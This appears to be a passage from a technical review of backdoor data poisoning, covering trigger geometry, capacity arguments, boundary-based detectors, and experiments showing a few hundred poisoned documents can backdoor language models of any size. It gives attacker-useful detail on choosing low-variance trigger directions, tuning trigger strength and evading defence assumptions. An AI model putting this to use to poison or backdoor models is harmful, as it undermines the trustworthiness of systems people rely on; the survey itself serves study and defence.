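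The advantage was much larger on points drawn to resemble MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack success rate for 3s against 8s was 0.97 for the neuron and 0.15 for the linear model. For pullovers against coats the rates were 0.95 and 0.07, and for ships against birds 0.53 and 0.33. On the digits, however, the neuron classified 97% of trigger-free inputs correctly and the linear model 85%, although the theory gives both models the same clean accuracy. The fitted models must therefore differ in some way that the theory leaves out, which may account for part of the gap in attack success.

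The theory also fixes the feature direction in advance, whereas a real network has to learn it. Proposition 2 in the paper suggests that training would find a direction close to the trigger, because the curvature that the poison creates is proportional to the overlap between u and v. A direction with no overlap gives no detector. A random direction in d dimensions typically has 1/√d of the maximum overlap, or about 3% for d = 1,000, so a model with frozen random features behaves almost like the linear one. This is the case of *lazy training*, which hardly changes the internal features, unlike *feature learning*, which changes them to fit the data.

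For directions in between, part of the trigger acts through the squared feature and the rest through the linear weights. The squared feature is the more efficient route when the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% at π = 0.01 and 10% at π = 0.0001. Seddik and Seddik let gradient descent choose u along with the other parameters at π = 0.1. The overlap was 95% of the maximum for α = 4 and 64% for α = 16, the latter only just above the 56% crossover for that poison fraction. The success rate was still within 0.03 of the best any direction could give. The training loss does not measure attack success, so the near-optimal result is a by-product of fitting the poisoned examples.

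The derivation uses one squared feature rather than a deep network, and it assumes unlimited training data and bell-shaped classes. The best evidence that its conclusion holds beyond this setting is Seddik and Seddik's comparison of the same network trained in a lazy and in a feature-learning way. The feature-learning version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction, on synthetic data and on all three image datasets. They also suggest that the feature-learning law may explain why a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor language models of different sizes, though even under this law the trigger must be stronger as π falls.

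### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) work out how much freedom a model needs before an attacker can backdoor it. They study a general learner that picks a rule with the fewest training errors from a fixed family. They assume that some rule h\* in the family labels every ordinary input correctly, and that the trigger doesn't change an input's true label. For an attack to count as successful, they require that some rule in the family fit all the clean and poisoned examples without error, and that the attack work no matter how many clean examples the learner has.

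*Memorization capacity* measures how much freedom a family of rules has beyond matching h\* on ordinary inputs. The family can memorize k non-overlapping sets of inputs on top of h\* if, for every way of giving each set one of the two labels, it contains a rule that reproduces those labels and still agrees with h\* on ordinary inputs with probability one. The memorization capacity is the largest such k. Each memorized set can hold a separate backdoor, so a capacity of k allows k triggers at once. A learner can have a large capacity in the usual sense but no memorization capacity if it needs all of its capacity for the task.

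Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over the sets that the available triggers can produce, is at least one. If the capacity is zero, every rule that gives triggered inputs the attacker's label also misclassifies some ordinary inputs, with a probability above zero. A large enough clean training set will contain some of those inputs, so no rule can fit all the training data without error.

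A linear boundary through the origin has zero capacity if the data fill a solid convex shape around it, because any rotation moves the boundary across inputs that really occur. The bell-shaped clouds on the graph paper also fill the page, yet poison did plant a backdoor there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the classes on the graph paper overlap, which its assumptions exclude, and the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Zero capacity rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged however much clean data there is, but one that lowers it slightly may still be possible.

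Now suppose the data fill only part of the space. If every ordinary sign has the same yellowness, which we can call zero, the signs lie on a horizontal line. Let R be the largest absolute score that h\* gives any clean training example. Adding the term −(2R/α)x₂ to the score leaves the scores of ordinary signs unchanged, because they have x₂ = 0. A stop sign with a sticker has x₂ = α, so its score falls by 2R, from at most R to at most −R, and its label becomes "speed limit". The construction works for any α above zero because ordinary signs do not vary in yellowness.

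If each input has d measurements and the data fill only s dimensions, at least d − s directions are free in this way, and the memorization capacity is at least d − s. The attacker may not need to know which directions these are. A random direction of length one has a component of about √(s/d) inside the data's subspace, which is about 0.08 for 150,000 pixel values and data that fill 1,000 dimensions. Nearly all of a random trigger therefore lies in the unused directions. If every ordinary input is farther from the true boundary than the length of the component inside the subspace, adding the trigger does not change the input's true label. Manoj and Blum prove that the attack then succeeds with high probability if d is large enough compared with s.

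A rule that is more flexible than the true rule can include a trigger region even when the data fill the whole space. In a one-dimensional example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a rule may switch its answer up to d times along the line. If the true rule switches only s times, the remaining switches can create at least (d − s)/2 islands, rounded down, where the answer differs from the true rule's, because each island takes one switch to enter and one to leave. The islands have to be so small that an ordinary input has zero probability of landing on one.

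A learner can also expose a backdoor attack by limiting the length of its weight vector. Suppose the clean classes lie at least γ from the best linear boundary, and the learner requires scores of at least 1 on one side and at most −1 on the other, with a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. A trigger no longer than γ would have to change the score by 2, which takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. No permitted rule fits both the clean and the poisoned data, so with enough poisoned examples the training loss stays above zero and reveals the attack. To set the limit, the learner has to know roughly how wide the gap between the clean classes is.

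### Removing poison and learning despite it

Most defences try to find and delete the poisoned examples. A learner could instead keep them and train the model to ignore the trigger. Manoj and Blum show that, under their assumptions, the two tasks are nearly equivalent.

The first task, *backdoor filtering*, is to discard enough poisoned examples that training on the rest gives a robust classifier. Training here means minimising the error under the worst permitted trigger for each example. The second task, *robust generalization*, is to produce from the poisoned data, by any method, a classifier that labels new inputs correctly with or without a trigger.

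Once the poisoned examples are filtered out, a learner can train a robust classifier on what is left. Manoj and Blum prove this for training sets in which up to a third of the examples are poisoned. They also prove that a robust learner can be used to filter the data. A robust classifier labels a triggered stop sign "stop", and its disagreement with the attacker's label can guide the filter. In this direction, filtering a set with a poison fraction of π requires a robust learner that tolerates 2π, and π can be at most one sixth. Manoj and Blum attribute the gap to their analysis, so it may not be a real difference between the tasks. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), Manoj concludes that robust learners must filter the data at least indirectly under these conditions.

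The result requires a learner that knows the set of triggers the attacker might use and can minimise the worst-case error, which can be computationally intractable. The proof also relies on classical theory that relates a model family's flexibility to the number of examples it needs. That theory doesn't explain why deep networks work on new inputs, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge, so the result doesn't automatically apply to deep networks. In their trial on handwritten digits, the worst-case training loss rose with the poison fraction, as their theory predicts. Classifiers with a low worst-case training loss also resisted the trigger on new images.

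### What the boundary looks like in trained networks

Researchers can measure how far an image network's decision boundary lies from particular inputs, even though they can't draw the full boundary. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues search, for each label, for the smallest pattern that moves inputs from other classes to that label. In a backdoored network, the pattern for the target label tends to be unusually small. In a sample run of their code on a backdoored traffic-sign network, the typical pattern had a size of 64, measured by adding up how strongly it covers each pixel. For one label the size was 16, and the code flagged that label as suspicious. We would expect such a small pattern to work for one label if the network had learned to respond to a small sticker on any sign.

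Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, mapped the boundary over a larger area. They chose three images without a trigger, treated each as a point, and drew the plane through them. They extended this plane well beyond the images, placed a grid of 100 by 100 points on it, turned each point back into an image and recorded the network's label. In clean networks, the labels of the three images covered large areas, but in backdoored networks those areas were smaller and the target label surrounded them. In some backdoored networks, the target label covered as much as 80% to 90% of the area on average over 20 maps.

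Su and colleagues used the shrinkage to detect backdoors and tested the method on seven attacks. For each of four combinations of dataset and architecture, they used 20 clean networks and 20 networks backdoored by each attack. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The average over the seven attacks was between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the combination. The reverse search from *Neural Cleanse* averaged between 0.77 and 0.89, and scored only 0.54 for one attack. Short paths are therefore a common but far from universal sign of a backdoor.

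The maps have exceptions too. Networks with a WaNet backdoor, which is triggered by slightly warping the image, had *larger* clean areas than unpoisoned networks. An attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image escaped a second detector, which measures how unevenly the map is divided among the labels. Three of the seven attacks alter the model or its training instead of only adding data. Most experiments with poisoned data used a 10% poison fraction. At 1%, the detector was weaker, partly because some of the attacks were also weaker.

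The maps also don't show how often the network gives the target label to real photographs, because most points on the plane are extrapolations that look like no photograph. The changes are largest where no ordinary data constrain the network, which fits the idea of spare capacity fairly well. The maps can't show whether the trigger's region is truly isolated, because two areas that look separate on a flat slice may connect through one of the thousands of other dimensions.

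Triggered images tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than clean ones. Rajabi and colleagues, cited by Su and colleagues, found this by adding random noise to images and estimating how far each was from a change of label. The detector *MDTD* (2023) uses this distance to screen inputs one at a time. It estimates the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label and flags the input if that estimate is too many standard deviations from the values for a few clean images.

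Short paths and large distances are compatible because they are measured from different starting points. The shortest path from a clean image into the target region is short, but the planted trigger can move the image farther than that, leaving it deep inside the region. Removing the trigger restores the original label, so a triggered image can be no farther from the boundary than the distance the trigger moved it.

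Other measurements support this. *Cassandra* (2020) reports that the perturbations needed to push images across the boundary have less energy in a backdoored network. According to *Odyssey* (2020), the directions from different images to their nearest boundary points are more closely aligned in backdoored networks, as expected if many images share the same short route out of their class.

All of these distances depend on how we measure a change to an image. A trigger can be a change of style that alters every pixel differently in every photograph, so there is no small, fixed patch to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that searches for a fixed patch fail to detect such backdoors. The distance may still be short when measured in the network's internal features, where a change of style can be a single step.

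An attacker who controls training can defeat boundary measurements more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes how a malicious trainer can deliver a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet gives the wrong answer when an input is slightly changed in the right way. Such a change exists for any input, but finding it takes a secret key that only the trainer has. An attacker with only write access is not assumed to do this, but the construction means a normal-looking boundary does not prove that a model is clean.

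### A feature like any other

A small change to the input can also lead a clean network to some labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, answer "tennis ball", even though nobody poisoned the data. Deer antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The team then created such a feature artificially by pasting hats onto photographs of cats in the training set and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other test images pushed the network towards "cat".

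A data set of cats in hats is plausible, and training is supposed to find rules like one that links hats to cats. A detector that flagged the hats would need a criterion that didn't also flag the antlers. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a backdoor trigger is a feature like any other, and that no method can distinguish triggers from other features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof, but the examples are hard to dismiss.

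Every defence depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal features, so an attacker can design them to blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, which excludes larger triggers such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can use examples that do. Certified defences assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, but real data contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples.

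Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, which is harder for an attacker to avoid. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The *strength* of the feature is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. Before poisoning, triggered inputs should rarely get the target label, so g(0) is low. For the attack to work, g has to be high once all the poisoned examples are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

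The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight versions of the attack, training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data for each. In seven of the eight, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. The exception was a dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the estimated strength was close to zero. When the team used random subsets of 30% instead, the separation was nearly perfect for this attack too.

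Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data worked well. In one attack that poisoned 1.5% of the data, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85% and lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 85%. But the method requires considerable computation, and it resolves the hat problem only by assuming that the strongest feature is the planted one. If a natural feature is stronger, the method will remove examples of that feature. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because an attacker could use the stronger feature as a trigger anyway.

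### Language models

A language model has no short list of labels, so there is no single boundary to move. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A backdoor is a change in these probabilities that depends on the trigger. Let θ₀ be the parameters the model would have had without the poison, T(x) the prompt x with the trigger added, and y\* an answer the attacker wants. The attacker needs p_θ(y\* | T(x)) to be much larger than p_θ₀(y\* | T(x)), while p_θ(y | x) stays close to p_θ₀(y | x) for every answer y to an ordinary prompt x. As with the baseline in image classification, the comparison with θ₀ is needed because some phrases would change a clean model's answer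 too.

Part of this geometry also applies to language models. At each step, the network turns the text into a list of internal features, and the last layer computes a score for each token that is linear in those features. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the trigger changes the features by Δh, and w_a and w_b are the weights for tokens a and b, the log-ratio changes by (w_a − w_b)ᵀΔh. Training on poisoned data can increase this change by altering the last layer's weights, or by making the earlier layers respond to the trigger with a larger Δh, which is feature learning again. The attacker can't gradually increase a strength α in the prompt, because a phrase is either present or absent, but can choose a longer or rarer phrase.

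An evaluator can recover something like a boundary by sorting answers into two groups, such as refusals and compliance, and checking which group is more likely. This loses information because a language model usually samples its answers at random according to their probabilities. A trigger could raise the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to 40% without moving this boundary, because harmless answers would still be more likely. For long answers, looking only at the most likely token at each step can overstate how often the model gives a particular answer. If a model gives each of 20 chosen tokens a probability of 95%, it produces the exact sequence only 36% of the time.

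## Which triggers and which poisoned examples move the boundary most

The formulas so far assume a given trigger direction and randomly chosen stop signs. A real attacker chooses the direction, the strength and the examples, and some choices need far less poison or a far weaker trigger than others. The best choices depend on the training data, so the attacker may need to know something about it.

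### Keeping poisoned examples away from clean data

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that an effective attack hardly changes the model's predictions on the original data, provided those data lie far from the poisoned examples. They base this *adaptability hypothesis* on kernel-based models, which label an input by comparing it with the training examples. The simplest kind averages the training labels, giving nearby examples more weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, an example one standard deviation away has a weight of 0.61, and one five standard deviations away has a weight of 0.000004. A cloud of poisoned examples five standard deviations above the ordinary signs has almost no effect on their labels, but it decides the label of any sign that a sticker moves into it.

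In a linear classifier, poisoned examples change the score of every input, even distant ones, and ordinary signs keep their labels only because the changes mostly cancel. The hypothesis fits flexible models better, and Xian and colleagues report experiments on deep image networks that are consistent with it.

It doesn't specify how far is far enough. Wang and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, address this with bounds on the poisoned model's errors. Their attacker draws a share π of all training examples, from both classes, adds the step αv to each and gives them all the target label. Let R be the average error in the model's predicted probabilities. The upper bounds are

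$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{1-\pi} + K\left(\frac{\omega}{1-\pi}\right)^{q}, \qquad R_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{\pi} + K\left(\frac{\omega}{\pi}\right)^{q}$$

where K and q are constants that depend on how the error is measured, with q at most 1. They hold if α is at least four times the gap between the class centres, measured along the trigger direction. A trigger at right angles to that gap always meets this condition.

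R_mix is the model's error on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples as the training set. For many learning methods, it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The bound for triggered inputs divides R_mix by π because those inputs make up only a fraction π of the mixture. With π = 0.01, a model can have an average error of 0.001 and still be off by 0.1 on every triggered input.

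The other term measures overlap:

$$\omega = \max_{i}\, \Pr\left[\,\left|(x-m_i)^\top v\right| \ge \alpha/4 \;\middle|\; y = i\,\right]$$

This is the probability that a clean input lies more than α/4 from its class centre mᵢ along the trigger direction, for whichever class has the higher probability. Where clean and poisoned examples overlap, similar inputs have conflicting labels, and extra data cannot resolve the conflict. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which depend on how dense the clean data are about one trigger's length from a class centre. If that density is appreciable, some error remains even when the model has learned the poisoned mixture perfectly.

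The bounds therefore depend on the poison fraction π, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. Increasing π raises the bound on clean inputs and lowers the bound on triggered ones. A stronger trigger lowers both bounds by reducing ω, which falls very quickly for bell-shaped data. With π = 0.01, increasing the trigger from 12 to 16 noise units reduces ω/π from 0.27 to 0.006.

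### Why low-variance directions are cheapest

For a bell-shaped class, ω depends only on the trigger's strength divided by the standard deviation of the clean data in the trigger's direction. A trigger of fixed strength therefore separates poisoned from clean examples best when it points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. Wang and colleagues prove that this direction minimises both bounds.

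In the graph-paper example with π = 0.01, the linear model needed a trigger of 25 noise units for 90% success, and the quadratic neuron needed 7.7. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01 for the yellowness of a sign's lower edge and 0.2 for the sign's brightness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The linear model would then need a change of 0.25 in yellowness, which a pale yellow sticker could supply, or 5 in brightness, which is impossible. The quadratic neuron would need 0.08 in yellowness or 1.5 in brightness, so even a network that learns features could not be attacked with a brightness trigger.

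The formula that Seddik and Seddik derive for the length of a trigger in noise units, T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, leads to the same conclusion. If v is one of the data's principal directions, with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, so the required strength, which is proportional to 1/T, is proportional to s. This contradicts their written explanation. They write that a trigger needs less strength along a direction of large variance because it is already large in noise units, but dividing by a large standard deviation makes it small. Their experiments on image data used the direction of largest variance, which by the formula requires the strongest trigger. Attackers who chose a direction of smaller variance should need weaker triggers than those experiments suggest.

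A trigger can also work well in a direction that does not look low-variance. Take two neighbouring pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, whose correlation is 0.99. A trigger that brightens both equally fits this correlation and has a T of about 3.5. A trigger that brightens only one has a T of about 35 because, although each pixel's own variance is unchanged, the difference between them hardly varies. This may help explain why small patches with sharp edges work so well as triggers. The bounds of Wang and colleagues do not capture this advantage because they use only the variance along v.

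If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, ω is zero for every α above zero, so a trigger of any size succeeds. The same is true in Manoj and Blum's construction, but this result covers any learner whose error on the poisoned mixture shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean data. A linear classifier doesn't always meet this condition, because one flat boundary may not fit three clusters of points. Wang and colleagues also extend the result to generative models. In their test, an image generator that normally draws the digits 0 to 9 learned to draw a 7 with a square patch when given an extra label, "10". Its ordinary digits stayed close to the training images.

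When the clean data vary in every direction, the required strength α depends on the size of the training set, because the poisoned model has to improve with more data as fast as a clean model does. For bell-shaped classes and a fixed poison fraction, α² has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million therefore raises α by only 22%. Because the poison fraction is fixed, the number of poisoned examples also grows with n. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the fraction shrinks to zero.

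### How much of the covariance the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the covariance matrix of the clean data to find the best trigger direction, but can find a good one with much less knowledge. For a random direction, the average T² is the mean of 1/s² over the data's principal directions, where s is the standard deviation along each direction. The smallest values of s dominate this mean. Suppose that s is 0.01 for 1% of the directions and 1 for the rest. The best trigger then has T = 100, and a trigger along a high-variance direction has T = 1. A random trigger, which requires no knowledge of the covariance, has T of about 10.

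Regularisation limits the advantage of low variance. Flynn and colleagues analyse linear classifiers with a penalty λ on large weights, and in their formulas the quantity that takes the place of T² is

$$G = v^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}v$$

where τ is a positive number that depends on the loss, the penalty and the ratio of measurements to examples. G is largest for the principal direction with the smallest variance, where it equals 1/(λ + τs²). Once τs² is much smaller than λ, a further drop in variance gains the attacker almost nothing. Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class centres, which is true of most random directions when there are many measurements.

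Experiments vary in how well they isolate the effect of the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues simulated two classes in a plane, with a variance of 3 along the line between the class centres and ½ perpendicular to it. Triggered inputs had the lowest error when the trigger was perpendicular to the line. The simulation doesn't show whether this was because the variance was lower in that direction or because the direction was perpendicular to the class difference. They also compared four published attacks on CIFAR-10. The three newer attacks, including the image-warping attack WaNet, changed low-variance pixels by more standard deviations than the simple BadNets patch did. This fits the theory, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

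Flynn and colleagues tested the effect of the trigger's direction on a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images as airplanes or cars. They kept the trigger's strength at 0.5 and pointed it along each principal direction of the image data in turn. The attack worked best along directions of low variance, as the linear theory predicts.

### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

When Flynn and colleagues fix the test trigger and strengthen only the training trigger, attack success peaks and then falls along with the classifier's weight on the trigger direction. For the squared loss, the average weight is

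$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where A, B and C don't depend on α. The weight is highest at α\* = √(B/C) and then falls towards zero.

The yellowness weight in the worked example has the same form. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, its size is 0.0084α/(1 + 0.0050α²). When the trigger is weak, the denominator is close to 1, so the weight grows in proportion to α. When the trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples. The model has to lower the score at the centre of the poisoned cloud from 0.69 to −1, and a weight of size 1.69/α does that. The weight is largest in size, at 0.059, when the trigger strength is about 14.

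The same happens with the logistic loss, which most classifiers use in some form. This loss is close to zero for examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence, so very easily fitted poisoned examples stop influencing the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight then falls at least as fast as (log α)/α.

Seddik and Seddik, who use the same strength in training and at test time, find that success levels off instead of falling. The trigger then moves a sign's score by αh(α) = Aα²/(B + Cα²), which keeps rising towards A/C. The exact weights of the linear model, with 1% of the stop signs poisoned, give these success rates:

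| Trigger strength in training | Success with a test trigger fixed at 25 | Success with the training strength at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 14% |
| 14 | 96% | 63% |
| 25 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 58% | 97% |
| 100 | 28% | 98% |

An attacker limited to a sticker of strength 25 does better with a weaker trigger in the training images. Wang and colleagues' finding that larger triggers work better also assumes that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. In one of their tests, making a corner patch more visible raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 99%.

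A and C are both nearly proportional to πG, the poison fraction times G, so the best training strength α\* is proportional to 1/√(πG) and the greatest weight to √(πG). Cutting the number of poisoned examples to a quarter doubles the best training strength and halves the greatest weight. A trigger in a low-variance direction has a larger G, so its weight peaks higher and at a weaker training strength.

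To calculate α\* exactly, the attacker would need the class centres, the covariance and the victim's regularisation penalty. A rough guess works nearly as well, because the peak is broad. In the worked example, any training strength from 10 to 20 gives at least 94% success with the fixed sticker.

Flynn and colleagues also found the peak in the ResNet-18 with 5% poison, averaging over 25 runs. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in a corner, and its strength at test time was 0.5. Clean accuracy kept rising as the training trigger became stronger. The linear theory doesn't cover such a network, so the agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one architecture, one pair of classes and one poison fraction.

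Clean accuracy rises as α grows because the model recovers from the damage that faint triggers do. For losses such as the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that, with ample data, the trained weights approach those of a model fitted without the poisoned examples as α grows. They also measured the random error in the weights, which makes the recovery visible in the accuracy. In logistic regression on airplanes and cars, with about one measurement for every three examples, this error accounted for 20% of the variance in the scores, compared with less than half a percent for the weight on the trigger.

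### The case for examples near the boundary

*The Eminence in Shadow* is concerned with where the poisoned examples lie relative to the boundary. It argues that a few relabelled examples between two classes can change the model's answers more cheaply than the same number inside a class. The argument uses the network's internal features z and the average features μ₁ and μ₂ of the two classes. The *ambiguous boundary band* is the set of points that satisfy

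$$\left|\left(z - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)^{\!\top}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

On the graph paper, this is a thin vertical strip around the clean boundary. The model's confidence is low there, so a small shift in the boundary can change its predictions. If few ordinary inputs lie in the strip, few of them change label. The attacker therefore wants triggered inputs to land in the strip and the model to assign the strip to the target class.

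The band is emptier when the classes are better separated. About 5% of ordinary signs lie within 0.2 noise units of the boundary when S = 1.5, but fewer than one in ten thousand do when S = 4. The argument therefore applies better to a network with well-separated features than to the overlapping clouds on the graph paper.

According to Proposition 1, the main theoretical result of *The Eminence in Shadow*, after the attacker relabels k examples in the band, the share of the band not assigned to the target class shrinks exponentially with k. Clean accuracy drops at most in proportion to how far the parameters move. In its experiments, the paper reports at least 90% attack success with a poison fraction of at most 0.01%, which is five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It lists 0.05% as the lowest fraction at which any of nine earlier attacks reached 90%.

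### Testing the proof

The proof of Proposition 1 rests on several assumptions, and some of them do much of the work:

- **The loss is strongly convex**, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction around the clean optimum. *The Eminence in Shadow* calls this a strong assumption, and the loss of a deep network generally doesn't satisfy it.
- **Each poisoned example moves the parameters independently of the others.** This ignores the strong interaction between examples that share a trigger.
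- **Each example moves the band towards the target class on average.** The proof takes this from the way the attacker builds the attack. It is close to what the proposition is supposed to establish.

The proof's exponential guarantee applies only when the total push from the k poisoned examples exceeds a threshold set by the width of the band. By the proof's influence formula, each example's push is at most proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. For a band of fixed width, k must then grow in proportion to N, so the proof guarantees success for a large enough *fraction* of poisoned examples. Only the experiments support the claim that five or ten examples are enough in a large training set.

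Across six architectures, three image collections, three levels of attacker knowledge and both kinds of labelling, all but two of the 108 reported success rates are at least 90% (the other two are 87.4% and 88.1%). These rates alone don't show that the boundary argument explains the attack's success. The attackers fit the trigger to a stand-in network, so it might move some inputs across the model's boundary even without poisoning. Proposition 1 also assumes that the examples are relabelled, so it doesn't cover the clean-label version of the attack, which works almost as well.

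Clean accuracy fits the theory less well. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, the three convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy. Ten poisoned images should have almost no effect on clean accuracy if the parameters move as little as the proof assumes, so either the theory is incomplete or the clean and poisoned networks differed in some way besides the poison.

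### Does the position of the original example matter?

*The Eminence in Shadow* reports that a relabelled example near the boundary moves a network's parameters about ten times as far as one inside a class. In a linear classifier with squared loss, the example inside the class has the larger effect. A stop sign on the boundary has a score of 0, so relabelling it as −1 creates an error of 1. A stop sign at the class centre has an error of 1.69 after relabelling, so it changes the classifier more. The boundary example needs only a small change in score to switch its predicted label, but that is no reason to expect it to have a larger effect on other inputs.

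To study which examples to poison, He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, model two classes as discs in a plane and train a support vector machine, which places a straight boundary midway between the closest points of the two classes. The attacker takes one example from the source class, adds the trigger and relabels it. If the poisoned point is close to the source class, the boundary must pass between them, so a triggered input needs a shorter step to cross it. Poisoning an example near the centre of the source class can therefore give a higher success rate than poisoning one near the boundary.

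If the poisoned point falls inside the source disc, no straight line can separate the labels. When there are many clean examples, the point will then have little effect on the boundary of a support vector machine that tolerates some errors. A trigger too weak to move a central example out of its class may still work on an example near the edge.

He and colleagues then compared boundary examples with random ones in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, using boundary examples lowered the success rate of all four attacks by two to six percentage points. For the *BadNets* patch, it fell from 99.9% to 93.6%. Selecting examples that a network repeatedly learns and forgets during training worked slightly better than random choice. It raised the success rate of an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image from 89.7% to 93.1%.

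The comparison by He et al. counts against a general rule that examples near the boundary have the most influence. It doesn't refute *The Eminence in Shadow*, because He et al. select examples by where they lie before the attacker adds the trigger, and that paper is mainly concerned with where they lie afterward.

Both methods need information about the data. The attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow* needs features from a stand-in network and some data from the victim's distribution to locate the band, but not the victim's own training examples. A stand-in dataset 5% as large as the training set gave success rates of 90% to 92.5%, and one 15% to 20% as large gave at least 99.5%. He et al. assume that the attacker can read the clean training set and train a stand-in network on it to find the examples about which the network is least confident. Picking examples at random requires neither that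 access nor a stand-in network, and with no defence in place its success rate was at most a few percentage points lower.

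## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Under the formulas for the boundary shift, the attacker has to supply only the poisoned examples. Someone else can supply the clean ones, and the attacker never has to see them, so write access to some of the training data is enough in principle. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example is enough for certain models. For large networks, researchers have had to find the number of examples needed by experiment.

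### An attacker who has never seen the training set

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed that the attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor any of its training data, and can add only a few examples. At the time, most research on poisoning let the attacker supply a large part of the training set, such as 20%.

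The team split about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people into three separate sets for training a face recognition network, creating poisoned images and testing. The attacker added a picture of glasses to some faces, labelled them with the name of a target person and added them to the training set. With 57 of these poisoned images, about 0.01% of the data, the trained network identified about 90% of faces with those glasses as the target person. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.8% for a network trained without poisoned images.

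The number of poisoned examples needed depended strongly on the trigger. When the training images showed the glasses only faintly, 57 images gave over 90% success with medium-sized purple sunglasses, but only 7% with large black-framed glasses. With 577 images, every pair of glasses exceeded 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face. The formulas for the linear model also require more poisoned examples when the trigger is weaker.

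Two features of the experiment helped the attacker. The attacker's photographs came from the same collection as the victim's, so they closely resembled the training data. The victim also balanced the classes by showing the network 90 images of each person in every pass through the data. If the target person had a few hundred clean images, the 57 poisoned ones made up at least a tenth of the images with that person's name, and adding photographs of other people would not have changed that share. The experiment shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without seeing the training set, but it doesn't test whether a larger training set dilutes the poison.

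### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Research on language models usually described the amount of text an attacker can poison as a share of the training text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or on the number of poisoned documents. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each combination three times, producing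 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by *perplexity*, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. If the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, the text has visibly broken down. At every model size, 250 or 500 poisoned documents were enough for the trigger to raise perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, while the attack failed with 100.

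The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned fraction was 22 times smaller.

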